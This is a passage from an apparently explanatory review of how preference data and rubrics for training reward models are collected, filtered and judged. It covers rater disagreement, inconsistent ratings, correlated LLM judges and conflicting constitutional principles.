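NVIDIA's later models scored even higher on the main part, and one trained with HelpSteer2-Preference reached 94.1%. By the time of HelpSteer3, Wang and colleagues considered RewardBench too easy and too dependent on accidental clues, such as correct maths answers appearing in a different format from wrong ones, so they switched to RM-Bench and JudgeBench. RM-Bench takes good answers from one AI model and inserts errors, sometimes by changing a single word, and people check the results. JudgeBench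 compares correct and incorrect answers to questions about knowledge, reasoning, maths and code.

These tests suit a developer who wants a model to recognize errors, but by design they contain few pairs on which careful people would disagree. They therefore don't penalize a reward model that treats an 84–16 split as if everyone agreed. Liu and colleagues noticed that benchmark pairs tended to have a very clear winner. They suspect this helps explain their own gains, because the strict requirements for building the pairs might favour models trained on clear preferences.

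Skywork's best standard model averaged 85.8% on seven benchmarks, compared with 73.8% for the best earlier open model, which was almost nine times bigger. One of the seven, PPE Preference, comes closer to testing users' own choices because it uses votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two AI models. Liu and colleagues also trained reward models on many public datasets separately, which allows a comparison between filtered labels and Arena votes as training data.

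| Training data | Arena users' choices | Questions with known answers | RM-Bench | Average of seven tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 Arena votes | 69.4% | 60.3% | 58.4% | 61.7% |
| HelpSteer2 | 61.5% | 55.9% | 66.3% | 63.6% |
| HelpSteer3 | 65.5% | 59.6% | 70.4% | 68.2% |
| Skywork's 26 million pairs | 77.3% | 83.4% | 92.8% | 85.8% |

Among the separate public datasets, training on the Arena votes gave the best predictions of Arena users' choices, but both HelpSteer datasets had a higher average score. A developer who chose by the average would pick HelpSteer3, even if the goal was to predict Arena users' choices. The Arena votes did have an advantage on that test because they came from the same website. They also did slightly better than HelpSteer3 on questions with known answers, so the comparison doesn't show that filtered data are always better for recognizing correct answers.

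Skywork's model matched 77.3% of users' choices, more than any model trained on just one of the separate datasets, though it also had far more data. This is the best evidence that heavy filtering doesn't necessarily make a model worse at predicting users' choices. But a model gets the best possible accuracy by always choosing the more popular answer, so a high score doesn't show that it can predict how many people disagree.

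### What goes out with the disputed pairs

Zhang and colleagues, who included three of HelpSteer2's creators, studied the individual ratings that published datasets normally leave out. They released these ratings for HelpSteer2 and for MultiPref, a dataset of 10,000 pairs with four raters each. They also read samples of the pairs that raters disagreed on and found these common causes. A pair can have several causes, so the percentages don't add up to 100.

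| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Ambiguous prompt | 20% | 22% |
| Taste, for example in poetry | 14% | 22% |
| Two different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |
| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |

One user asked the AI to pretend to be a PostgreSQL database server. In one answer, the AI introduced itself as a reliable server, and in the other it displayed a command prompt and waited. Raters could reasonably prefer either, depending on what they thought the user wanted.

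If these samples are typical, filtering HelpSteer2 for agreement removes many more disagreements over length than disagreements caused by overlooked errors. The samples don't exactly match what the filter removes, because the researchers defined a disputed pair differently from NVIDIA's exclusion rule. The researchers also agreed only moderately when they classified the causes of disagreement, with kappas of 0.59 and 0.58.

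The correlation between an answer's verbosity and its helpfulness score fell from 0.26 in the first HelpSteer to 0.06 in HelpSteer2. Wang and colleagues welcomed this as a sign that length influenced raters less. But a correlation near zero would also appear if half the raters liked long answers and half disliked them. Zhang and colleagues' samples suggest that length mattered to many raters, but that they disagreed about how long an answer should be.

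An alternative to filtering is to keep every vote. Zhang and colleagues trained standard reward models on either the majority label or all the individual votes, and tested them on 500 new pairs each from MultiPref and HelpSteer2. Training on all votes slightly lowered accuracy in predicting individual choices, from 66.3% to 64.8% on MultiPref and from 68.3% to 67.8% on HelpSteer2. It also made the models less confident, but not specifically about disputed pairs.

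One test measured how often a model gave a smaller score gap to a strongly disputed pair than to another pair. Guessing would give 50%. On MultiPref, the model trained on majority labels scored 45.8% and the one trained on all votes scored 43.8%. On HelpSteer2, the figures were 48.2% and 48.9%. Even a model trained on every vote has to predict from the text of a new pair whether people will disagree about it, and these models didn't learn to do that.

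Zhang and colleagues got better results by changing what the model predicts. Their model predicts each answer's average score and how much people's scores vary, rather than a single score. They train it to match the mix of strong preferences, slight preferences and ties among the raters. It predicted choices about as accurately as the standard model and identified disputed pairs 61.5% of the time on MultiPref and 58.2% on HelpSteer2. Another version, which predicts how many raters will give each score from 1 to 5, reached 64.8% on HelpSteer2 but was slightly less accurate at predicting choices. These results are modest, but both versions need the votes that filtering discards.

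Filtering can still be useful despite these results. Zhang and colleagues recommend removing divisive prompts from tests of general ability, because an AI judge otherwise penalizes reasonable policies. On the 50 most divisive prompts they identified in one benchmark, the judge always preferred the answer that complied when another refused. The evidence on filtering training data is mixed, since OpenAI's attempts to clean its summarization dataset generally made the reward model less accurate. Developers could instead remove only raters who contradict themselves, but this requires asking raters the same question twice.

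### When a pooled reward chooses the minority's favourite

Keeping every vote also has a problem, which follows from the result by Siththaranjan and colleagues about average win rates. Suppose a user asks for help with a difficult email to a landlord. Answer A is a short, firm draft, B is a longer, polite one, and C is a long list of advice with no draft. Sixty percent of the raters rank them A, B, C because they want something brief, and the other 40% rank them B, C, A because they want more detail. Each rater is consistent, and the developer collects the same number of votes on each pair.

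| Comparison | Share choosing the first answer |
|---|---|
| A or B | 60% |
| A or C | 60% |
| B or C | 100% |

A wins an average of 60% of its votes, B wins 70%, and C wins 20%. B benefits because everyone prefers it to C. The standard reward model therefore puts B first, with scores of about 1.55 for B, 1.24 for A and 0 for C. It predicts that 58% of people would choose B over A, but only 40% would. If the developer had left out C, the same raters would have put A first.

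A developer might reasonably prefer B as a compromise, since no rater ranks it last and 40% rank A last. But the developer can't tell from the single set of scores that it has made this choice, or that most people would rather have A.

Now suppose calibration teaches all raters to apply a guideline that the shortest usable answer is best. They then rank the answers A, B, C. Average agreement on a pair rises from 68% to 100%, but the data no longer record that 40% of the raters like A least.

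Filtering also distorts the data. If the developer collects three votes per comparison under the original, open instructions and keeps only unanimous results, every comparison between B and C remains, but only 28% of those between A and B do. A wins 77% of the remaining A–B comparisons, so the published votes show perfect agreement, but the 60–40 split now looks like 77–23.

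## Repeated ratings by the same person in PRISM and PluriHarms

A developer who worries about teaching raters a rule could give them very little instruction. This gives better data only if people without a rule report preferences they already had. Two datasets with light instructions, PRISM and PluriHarms, can be used to check this because some of their raters judged the same or nearly the same thing more than once.

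### How the two projects collected their ratings

Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries and had them talk to 21 AI models. They asked each participant to hold six conversations, using their own prompts: two about anything, two about something that reflected their values, and two about something controversial where they lived. Up to four models answered the opening prompt, and the participant placed each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The software stored a score from 1 to 100 but didn't show it. The conversation then continued with the highest-scoring model, which gave two answers to each further message.

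Kirk and colleagues wrote no guideline on what makes an answer good, because they wanted descriptive data, which Röttger and colleagues compare to a survey. They expected some noise, since sliders are demanding to use and people may not turn feelings into numbers accurately. The priorities participants stated in a survey beforehand correlated only weakly with the reasons they later gave for their choices, though differences between topics and models may explain part of that.

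*PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026) collected ratings of prompts instead of answers. 100 people in the US each rated all 150 prompts from 0 to 100 for how harmful it would be if an AI assistant answered them helpfully and accurately. The instructions fixed only the ends of the scale, with a question about the weather at 0 and a request for help with child trafficking at 100. Raters used their own values and judgment in between. An AI model had written the prompts in sets of eleven variants on one topic, from harmless to clearly harmful, and Li and colleagues mostly kept variants from the middle of the range.

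### Four kinds of response

*Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) uses both datasets to argue that many ratings don't record a preference. It starts from survey research. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse reported that many people who answered the same political question months apart gave almost unrelated answers. They seemed to have no opinion but answered anyway, and researchers call such answers non-attitudes. Psychologists later found that people often construct a preference while answering, from whatever the question brings to mind. For example, they choose differently when told of a 90% survival rate than when told of a 10% mortality rate.

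Ghafouri and colleagues sort ratings into four kinds. Each of their examples consists of two or three scores that one PRISM participant gave to the same answer.

| Kind of response | What the rater did | Example | Suggested treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | Answered without having a preference | A friendly reply to "Hello", scored 10, 50 and 100 | Exclude it or give it less weight |
| Constructed preference | Put a judgement together on the spot | A neutral answer on whether Kanye West is a good role model, scored 87 and 54 | Improve the question and interpret the rating with caution |
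| Measurement artifact | Misread the answer or misunderstood the task | An answer that only repeated the user's message, scored 47 and 1 | Fix the task or screen the raters |
| Genuine preference | Reported a real view, perhaps a still unsettled one | An answer that agreed with a political statement, scored 63 and 85 | Use it for training |

To measure how common unstable ratings are, Ghafouri and colleagues looked for pairs of similar items rated by the same person, and called a pair inconsistent if its scores were at least 15 points apart. In PRISM, 136 of 683 pairs (19.9%) were inconsistent, compared with 240 of 673 (35.7%) in PluriHarms. In 44 of the inconsistent PRISM pairs, the prompt, answer and model were all identical. They classed 25 of these as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as artifacts and 1 as a genuine preference.

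Nobody in PluriHarms rated the same prompt twice, so the study compared each person's ratings of similar prompts with different wording. PluriHarms identified seven pairs of similar prompts and judged three of the pairs equivalent. On those three pairs, 70.8% of raters gave the two prompts scores within 15 points of each other, but 16.7% gave them scores more than 30 points apart. One rater gave 100 to a request for a way around a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a differently worded request for much the same thing.

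### What the counts include

Only 65 of the 136 inconsistent PRISM pairs had identical answers. In the other 71, the answers differed at least slightly, so the rater may have had a good reason to score them differently.

A robustness check in the appendix makes the 19.9% harder to interpret. At the same similarity threshold, it includes 43,933 pairs instead of 683, and 54.9% of them are inconsistent. Ghafouri and colleagues don't explain what the larger pool contains. A PRISM conversation that opens with four answers to one prompt has six pairs of different answers, so the 8,011 conversations could supply about 48,000 pairs. If the check matched pairs by prompt alone, the inconsistent ones are mostly cases where a person liked one answer more than another.

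The 44 exact repeats are better evidence, but Ghafouri and colleagues selected them because the scores differed. They don't report how many exact repeats got similar scores, so we can't tell from the 44 how often people contradict themselves. They also describe these as ratings on different occasions without giving times. After the opening prompt, PRISM participants saw two answers from the same model to each message, and a model can produce the same text twice. Some of the published examples, such as a thank-you for helpful advice, make sense only in the middle of a conversation. Some repeats may therefore be identical answers shown side by side, which a participant scored differently to pick a winner. PRISM records the turn for each score, so anyone can check this.

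Even when a person scores the same answer on separate occasions, a different score doesn't necessarily mean their preference has changed. Participants scored each answer next to others, so the neutral answer about Kanye West could reasonably get 87 beside three bad answers and 54 beside three good ones. This difference would not affect a reward model trained only on which answer won. But people's choices also vary, as the repeated comparisons in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* showed.

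Ghafouri and colleagues sorted the cases into kinds using their own interpretation. They called a case a non-attitude mainly when they couldn't think of any preference a person might hold about the exchange, so it largely follows from the definition that all 18 greetings and similar routine exchanges ended up in that category. They also argue that these failures are common in judgements about values, but only 4 of the 44 cases had ethical or political content, while 26 were routine exchanges or factual questions. This doesn't show that judgements about values are stable, because models may repeat themselves more often when they greet people.

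The 35.7% for PluriHarms has a different problem. In four of the seven pairs, Ghafouri and colleagues decided that one prompt was worse than the other, for instance because it asked for more personal details about students. In about 106 cases the rater scored the worse prompt more than 15 points higher. The appendix counts this as the correct response, but the same cases are among the 240 inconsistent ones. Without them the rate is about 20%. (The main text defines a correct response differently, but the published averages only fit the appendix's definition.)

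Results also differed among the three supposedly equivalent pairs. Two requests about finding weaknesses in an app got nearly the same average score, 48.2 and 49.3, although 22.2% of raters scored them more than 30 points apart. Some of these raters must have scored the first request higher and others the second, which looks like real instability. On the reactor pair, the average fell from 79.6 to 64.7, so raters as a group found one request milder, perhaps because it was about maximizing power output while the other was about ignoring alarms. A single researcher judged the two requests equivalent, and a rater who disagrees isn't being inconsistent. The dataset's design makes such differences likely, because the AI model wrote variants on a topic to differ in harm, and Li and colleagues could keep two of them.

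PluriHarms also contains evidence of stable views. Li and colleagues showed GPT-4.1 a person's scores on 100 prompts and had it predict that person's scores on the other 50. Its predictions were off by about 20 points on average, compared with 25 when it saw only the group's average scores. If people had answered at random, those 100 scores wouldn't have helped. Part of the improvement could come from a person's general habit of scoring high or low, rather than from consistent views about which prompts are worse.

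### Are the consistent raters right?

Ghafouri and colleagues report that more consistent raters scored prompts as 13.19 points more harmful on average, and that filtering out inconsistent raters flipped the majority harm label for 18.6% of prompts. They conclude that inconsistency makes harm labels more permissive, so it doesn't average out.

This analysis measures consistency in another way, without any repeated questions. Three AI models sorted the prompts into themes such as privacy or self-harm. For each rater, the researchers divided the variance of the scores within a theme by the variance to be expected in a random selection of the same rater's scores. A low ratio means that the theme largely determines the score. This invented example shows how a thoughtful rater can look inconsistent:

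| Prompt | Rater who judges the request | Rater who judges the topic |
|---|---|---|
| Self-harm: how to support a friend | 10 | 90 |
| Self-harm: asks for a method | 90 | 90 |
| Copyright: what the law allows | 10 | 20 |
| Copyright: how to sell pirated films | 90 | 20 |
| Average score | 50 | 55 |
| Inconsistency ratio | 1.5 | 0 |

Each rater might repeat their own scores exactly if asked again. The one who judges by topic has a perfect ratio, and is also harsher on average because they mark down harmless questions about a frightening subject. The link between consistency and harshness could therefore arise even if every rater's opinions were stable.

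The size of the effect is also uncertain. The 13.19 points are the difference between the average ratings of the more consistent and less consistent halves of the raters. Dropping one half would move the overall average by only half that, about 6.6 points, but the abstract gives a shift of over 13. To test the effect on labels, the researchers simulated majority votes by five raters. Drawing only from the consistent half changed the labels of 17 prompts, and drawing only from the inconsistent half changed 11. The 18.6% may combine the two, since 28 of 150 prompts is 18.7%. If so, filtering out inconsistent raters flips only 11.3% of labels. Labels also flip more easily here than in most datasets because so many of the prompts are borderline.

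A developer who dropped the inconsistent half of the raters would end up with a harsher standard of harm that nobody had written into a guideline. Ghafouri and colleagues say it is still unknown whether filtering or weighting raters by consistency improves a reward model.

### Noise and inattention

Ghafouri and colleagues answer several objections, including that a better statistical model of noise, with separate settings for each rater, could account for the inconsistencies. They reply that the four kinds of response need different treatment and that the errors they found tend to go in one direction.

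Suppose 84% of people with an opinion prefer answer A, but 30% of responses come from people without one. If those people choose at random, A gets 0.7 × 84% + 15% = 74% of the votes, and the learned reward gap between A and B shrinks from 1.66 to 1.04. The reward model is less confident but still ranks A first. If they all pick the longer answer instead, and that is B, A gets 59% and the gap shrinks to 0.36. Once such responses exceed about 40% of the total, the reward model ranks B first. The objection therefore holds when people without an opinion answer at random, but not when they share a habit. To correct for the habit, the developer would first have to identify which responses it affects.

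Another objection is that the raters weren't paying attention. Ghafouri and colleagues reply that inconsistencies persist among people who passed attention checks and did well on clear cases. This is true of PluriHarms, where Li and colleagues excluded eight people who failed a check, and the rest gave clearly harmful prompts an average rating of 92 and clearly harmless ones 6.6. Even there, three checks among 150 prompts can't rule out an occasional mistake with the slider. But the exact repeats come from PRISM, for which Ghafouri and colleagues report no such checks, and they attribute some of those cases to careless reading.

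Repeating questions costs little. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest showing each rater 5% to 8% of their items a second time, with at least 20 other items in between. Repeating 5% would add about $250 to a $5,000 project.

### What a repeated question misses

One rater may read "helpful" as informative and another as emotionally supportive. If each sticks to their own reading, each will repeat their own ratings and pass the test, although the two are measuring different things. The necklace raters would also pass by applying the rule they were taught. This is why Krippendorff ranks stability lowest among the types of reliability. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge the problem and recommend interviewing raters about how they understand the criteria.

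Some of the paper's advice could have the same effect. For answers with both strengths and weaknesses, Ghafouri and colleagues suggest asking raters about each quality separately. If the developer needs an overall judgement, they suggest telling raters how to weigh the qualities, for example to put accuracy before fluency. Ratings would become more stable because the developer had made the difficult decision for the raters.

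Repeating a question also can't reveal an influence that affects the rater in the same way both times. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) propose that the rater's state, including mood and attention, could be such an influence. They suggest that people under prolonged strain, for example from working with distressing material, may come to prefer answers that comfort the user immediately and leave advice until later.

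Their paper calculates what would follow if the effect exists, but contains no data from raters. Suppose a fifth of all ratings come from people under strain, who are 15 percentage points more likely than usual to choose the comforting answer. The comforting answer's overall share then rises by 3 points, say from 50% to 53%, and the learned reward gap between the two answers rises from 0 to 0.12. Collecting more ratings under the same conditions wouldn't remove the shift. Training the AI system on this reward can enlarge it, because in the standard formula the odds of the comforting answer grow by a factor of exp(0.12/λ), where λ is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the original model. With λ at 0.1, the odds more than triple.

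All of these numbers are illustrative. The evidence of strain comes mainly from content moderation, and Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk say that direct evidence about preference ranking is limited. The pilot they plan couldn't show that strain affects ratings, because it would test their measures of comforting language on versions of Tulu 3, an open model whose newly generated comparisons were judged by GPT-4o rather than people. To test the hypothesis, a developer would have to compare the same raters' choices before and after long exposure to distressing prompts.

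### Removing an error or supplying an opinion

A guideline removes error when it helps raters reach a judgement they would stand by anyway. The participant who gave scores of 47 and 1 to an answer that only repeated the question presumably didn't want such answers, and a reminder to read to the end would probably have led to a low score both times. A rule for scoring greetings would make raters just as consistent, but their scores would reflect the developer's opinion. The answer about Kanye West is a mixed case. The rater may have seen it as both balanced and evasive, and a rule about neutral answers would determine which of these counts towards the score.

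A developer can often distinguish these cases by having some raters judge each pair twice without the guideline and other raters judge it with the guideline. The figures here are invented:

| Choose A without the guideline | Repeat their own choice | Choose A with the guideline | Likely effect of the guideline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 84% | 73% | 97% | Removed errors |
| 50% | 50% | 95% | Supplied an opinion |
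| 50% | 100% | 95% | Overrode the opinion of almost half the raters |

Supplying an opinion can be reasonable. If raters really have no preference between two greetings, the developer overrides nobody by choosing the shorter one.

But users may have a preference even when a rater has none. PRISM participants asked their own questions, while paid raters often judge answers to other people's questions. Someone whose elderly parents keep falling may care a lot about which of two answers on home safety is better, even if a hired rater would choose at random. A developer who wants to predict users' choices should look for raters with a stake in the question before writing a rule.

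## Models as raters that follow a written rubric

A developer who finds human raters inconsistent can have a language model do the rating with a written rubric. The model's repeated judgements conflict much less often. In *Rubricon* (2026), GPT-5 mini checked AI answers against lists of criteria eight times, and its judgements agreed on 97.2% of the criteria, with an average kappa of 0.943. However, this shows only that the judgements are stable, which is the weakest evidence of reliability.

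In *Constitutional AI*, Anthropic had a model choose between answers using a constitution, a list of general principles. In 2025 and 2026, researchers increasingly used rubrics, which list criteria for a single prompt. Skywork's AI labelling also had a guideline for every pair. Because rubrics written by experts are scarce, models often write the criteria too. For *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), OpenAI models turned reference answers to medical and science questions into rubrics of 7 to 20 criteria, and labelled each criterion as essential, important, optional or a pitfall. An incidental detail in a reference answer can therefore become a requirement for every other answer.

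### How criteria become a reward

A rubric-based reward takes four steps to compute:

1. An expert or a model writes yes-or-no criteria for the prompt. Desirable features get positive weights and faults get negative ones.
2. The AI system writes an answer.
3. A grader, usually another language model, decides whether each criterion holds for that answer.
4. A formula turns these decisions into a total. In training, the AI system becomes more likely to write answers that score well. For preference data, the answer with the higher total wins.

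Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, use this formula, which ignores the minus signs of the faults' weights:

reward = (weights of desired features present + weights of faults avoided) / (sum of all weights)

Suppose a bank asks how to keep enough liquid assets through a market shock without forced sales. The first three criteria below are shortened from a sample task in *PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025), and the fourth is invented.

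| Criterion | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the formula for the liquidity ratio | +10 | Yes | Yes |
| Gives at least three numerical warning signs | +10 | No | Yes |
| Recommends borrowing arranged in advance | +7 | Yes | No |
| Recommends selling assets immediately | −8 | No | Yes |
| **Reward** | | 25/35 = 0.71 | 20/35 = 0.57 |

Answer A wins. If the author had given the fault a weight of −2, B would have won by 20/29 to 19/29 (0.69 to 0.66) with the same decisions from the grader. The weights therefore contain a judgement about how much each quality is worth relative to the others, and perfect agreement between graders can't show whether that judgement is right.

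The score also depends on the formula. PRBench subtracts the weights of any faults and divides by the sum of the positive weights alone, which gives 0.63 for A and 0.44 for B. An empty answer scores 0 under PRBench's formula but 8/35 = 0.23 under the training formula, which gives credit for avoiding the fault.

### How well graders match experts

PRBench takes its scoring method from OpenAI's HealthBench (2025), a medical test for which physicians wrote the criteria. PRBench covers law and finance, with 1,100 tasks and 19,356 criteria. Scale AI recruited 182 professionals to write them. The lawyers had law degrees, and the finance experts had a master's degree, a professional qualification or at least six years' experience. They assigned each criterion to one of six levels, from "critically important" to "critically detrimental", then chose a weight between −10 and 10. A second expert reviewed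 and edited each task. Independent experts later accepted 93.9% of the criteria as accurate, relevant and well constructed.

To test model graders, Akyürek and colleagues at Scale AI had two experts and several models apply the same rubrics to answers on 101 tasks. Agreement between the two experts, measured by kappa, was 0.589. The average kappa between a model and the experts was 0.603 for o4-mini, 0.605 for GPT-4.1 and 0.535 for Claude Haiku 4.5. The team chose o4-mini because it was cheaper.

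The best models therefore matched the experts about as well as the experts matched each other. But even the experts' agreement with each other fell below the customary threshold of 0.667, although the instructions called for objective criteria on which most readers would agree. A grader more accurate than the experts could also get a lower kappa, as *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles* (2026) points out in a study of student writing. In that study, human raters reached at least tentatively acceptable agreement on only 32 of 72 criteria in medicine and 5 of 31 in economics.

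Graders do less well in other settings. In *ResearchRubrics* (2025), a test of AI research reports, the models' agreement with people was at least 12 percentage points below the best agreement between people. The agreement measure, macro F1, averages how accurately the grader identifies each possible verdict. Agreement was 0.72 to 0.76 for yes-or-no verdicts and about 20 points lower when graders could also give partial credit. Some of that drop was expected because guesses match less often with three options.

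These comparisons all give people and models the same rubric. In *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026), annotators instead wrote their own rubrics for the same questions. The rubrics had 10.7 criteria on average, and two annotators' rubrics typically differed by 3.6 criteria. Only 46.7% of annotator pairs scored an answer within ten percentage points of each other. The analysis covers only ten assignments, but it includes disagreement about which criteria to use, which a fixed rubric hides.

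### Nine judges, about two votes

Developers often ask several models to judge the same item and treat agreement between them as a sign that the verdict is correct. This works well only if the models make different mistakes. If n judges have an average correlation of ρ between their errors, they provide about as much information as this number of independent judges:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

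Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven developers on 1,000 pairs of sentences. Each model judged whether one sentence followed from the other, contradicted it or did neither. The correct answer was the majority verdict of 100 people. The models' errors had a correlation of 0.391, so the nine judges were equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.2 independent ones. Even an unlimited number of such judges would be equivalent to only 1/0.391 = 2.6.

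The nine judges' majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, hardly better than the best single model's 71.8%. Independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94%. All nine agreed on 319 items and were wrong on 9% of them. In about half of these unanimous errors, the judges saw a contradiction where most people didn't. In Reidsma and Carletta's simulations, a model learned this kind of systematic error from its training labels.

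Some of these errors may be defensible minority views, because Kohli deliberately included items on which people disagreed. But the models' agreement would still mislead a developer who wants to predict the majority's choice.

Newer models are more accurate, but their errors are not more independent. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on pairs of answers from a reward-model benchmark. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three together provide about as much evidence as 1.4 independent judges. On this benchmark, frontier models from different companies shared errors about as much as models from the same company. A natural explanation is that models learn from similar data and methods, but the study doesn't identify the cause.

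Wrong labels in the benchmark could also explain part of the correlation. Suppose 5% of the labels are wrong, and three judges are right 97% of the time and err independently. All three will usually be marked wrong on the mislabelled items, so they will appear about 92% accurate, with an error correlation of 0.59. Hossain and colleagues found that flipping up to 10% of the labels hardly changed the correlation among ten judges built from smaller open models. But those judges were right only about 63% of the time, so wrong labels would affect their correlation less than that of more accurate judges.

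*Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (Franzone, Noël and colleagues, 2026) shows how agreement between models can support a preference dataset. One model labelled answers to legal questions, and a fixed rule used the labels to choose the winner of each pair. If the supplied documents didn't contain the answer, declining to answer won. Otherwise, the answers were compared on whether the model had attempted an answer, then on faithfulness to the documents, correctness and completeness, and the first difference decided the winner. When other models repeated the labelling, 91.7% of the pairs kept the same winner and only 1.2% reversed. This is good evidence that another model would apply the rule the same way, but it isn't evidence about whether lawyers would rank completeness last, because every model had the same rule.

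### Depression ratings and essay marks

For the generalizability study *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient*, Baihan Lin built 880 AI raters by combining 11 open models, five wordings of the request, two versions of the transcript, two ways of reading the model's answer and four ways of constructing a score. All 880 rated the same 189 interviews, and Lin compared their scores with the participants' own answers to an eight-question depression questionnaire.

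| Source of variation in scores | Share |
|---|---|
| Choice of model | 30.0% |
| Answer format affecting models differently | 15.8% |
| Stable differences between participants | 10.5% |
| Models scoring particular participants differently | 8.1% |

In total, 69% of the variation was unrelated to the participants. Much of that matters less for preference data, because a model's general harshness cancels out when it compares responses. But of the 31% that did involve the participants, only about a third (10.5 percentage points) was stable across raters.

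When Lin told the models to count only symptoms that participants explicitly reported, the share of people flagged as possibly depressed fell by a median of 27 percentage points. Reversing the meaning of the answer letters A to D, which has no clinical significance, shifted the share by a median of 21 points.

The raters' scores for the separate symptoms were highly consistent with each other (median Cronbach's alpha 0.91), but this consistency had almost no correlation (0.02) with how accurately a rater ranked the participants. A model can score consistently by spreading one general impression across all eight symptoms, much like the halo effect in job appraisal. Agreement across different wordings correlated much more strongly with accuracy (0.71), but choosing each model's set-up by this measure did no better than using a sensible default.

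Comparing with outside evidence helped more. Lin used questionnaire results from 40 participants to reset the raters' thresholds, which raised accuracy from 61% to 75% and cut disagreement between raters from 40% to 20%.

*Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (Song, Lee and Jiao, 2025) reports a different pattern in essay marking. Thirty students each wrote two stories and two emails in Chinese. Two trained human examiners and seven AI models scored each piece from 0 to 6. The models received the official rubric and scored sample essays, which resembles frame-of-reference training.

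The models differed less from one another in average severity than the examiners did, but they ranked the students less consistently. With two raters and two tasks of each type, the generalizability coefficient was 0.81 for the examiners and 0.71 for the models. Combining one examiner with two models gave more reliable scores than using three models. On the emails, adding a second model to a pair of one examiner and one model lowered reliability because it reduced the weight of the examiner's score.

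The study used only 30 students and two examiners. Its models date from 2024 or earlier, so the gap may be smaller now. The examiners had learned the same official standard, which may explain some of their consistency. Song and colleagues measured reliability, so the result doesn't show that the examiners' marks were more valid.

### When principles conflict

A constitution gives a rater several principles but may not rank them. For instance, a user with a headache could be told "Take an aspirin", which is more helpful, or "See a doctor", which refers the user to an expert. Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025), in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, call the freedom to choose in such cases discretion. They also quote Anthropic's explanation that a model using the company's earlier constitution, replaced in January 2026, drew one principle each time it compared two answers. That leaves the balance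 between principles largely to chance and to the model.

To measure discretion, Buyl and colleagues had GPT-4o decide which of two answers better fitted each of 21 principles, or whether neither did. They did this for the harmlessness part of Anthropic's 2022 dataset and for PKU-SafeRLHF, which has separate human labels for helpfulness and safety. The principles conflicted on 15% to 20% of the pairs. On the rest, they favoured either the same answer or neither.

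When the principles favoured one answer, people chose the other 28.9% of the time in Anthropic's data and 14.4% in PKU-SafeRLHF. Buyl and colleagues call these choices arbitrary, which seems too strong, because the crowdworkers had never received these 21 principles. They may have cared about something that wasn't on the list or disagreed with GPT-4o's reading of a principle. GPT-4o's choices went against the principles' consensus less than 1% of the time, as expected, since that consensus was based on its own judgements.

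For the pairs where principles conflicted, the researchers counted how often each principle won and gave it a priority score, using the same kind of formula that turns comparisons into rewards. A principle that scores 1 point higher than another wins 73% of their conflicts. In Anthropic's data, people gave high priority to rejecting conspiracy theories, racism and cruelty, and low priority to being helpful. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3 mostly gave top priority to democracy, human rights and respect for non-Western views.

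The next table shows how many pairs of principles each rater ranked in the opposite order from people's general preferences.

| Rater | Anthropic's data | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Two reward models trained on the dataset | 14% and 21% | 16% and 16% |
| GPT-4o | 35% | 25% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 37% | 22% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 53% | 16% |
| People judging only helpfulness | – | 26% |
| People judging only safety | – | 32% |

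Reward models learned people's priorities fairly well, while the general-purpose models' priorities differed from people's. But the last two rows show that changing the question shifted people's apparent priorities about as much as replacing people with a leading model did, though the margins of error are several points wide. Similarly, helpfulness had a low priority in Anthropic's data because the crowdworkers were asked about harm.

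### Predicting how people divide

A developer can train an AI rater to predict what share of people would prefer each answer, instead of having it choose a winner. Li, Li and colleagues (2025) developed two ways of doing this in *Judging with Confidence*. If several people have judged each pair of answers, the model learns to predict the share directly. If each pair has only one vote, the model outputs a probability p that the voter preferred answer B and receives a reward of 1 − (p − y)², where y is 1 if the voter did prefer B and 0 otherwise.

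This reward is highest on average when the model predicts the true share. In the necklace example, 84% of people prefer the long answer. A model that predicts 84% earns 0.866 on average, while one that predicts 100% earns 0.84. The rule therefore rewards the model for reporting the minority, unlike training that only teaches it to name the winner.

With the same total number of votes, 50,000 pairs with one vote each worked better than 5,000 pairs with ten votes each. For one model, Gemma-2-9B, the average squared error of the predicted shares was 0.076, down from 0.107 when the researchers only asked it to reason and state its confidence. The model also gave the same verdict 89% of the time when the researchers swapped the order of the answers, up from 81%.

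However, the votes came from Gemini 2.5 Flash playing randomly chosen people. The results show that one model can learn another model's spread of answers, which may differ from the spread among real people. The only test on human preferences used the majority verdict of three experts per pair. The trained Gemma matched that verdict 73% of the time and GPT-4 66%, but this test doesn't measure whether the model predicts the size of the minority. Like other methods that use anonymous votes, this one can't separate careless votes from differences in taste.

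### A standard that people can read and dispute

The best argument for a rubric is that people can see what it rewards, whereas they can't tell whether length, tone or accuracy decided a set of anonymous votes. A lawyer who objects to a PRBench score can find the criterion responsible, question its wording or weight, and suggest a change. PRBench's independent experts did this when they rejected about 6% of the criteria and gave written reasons.

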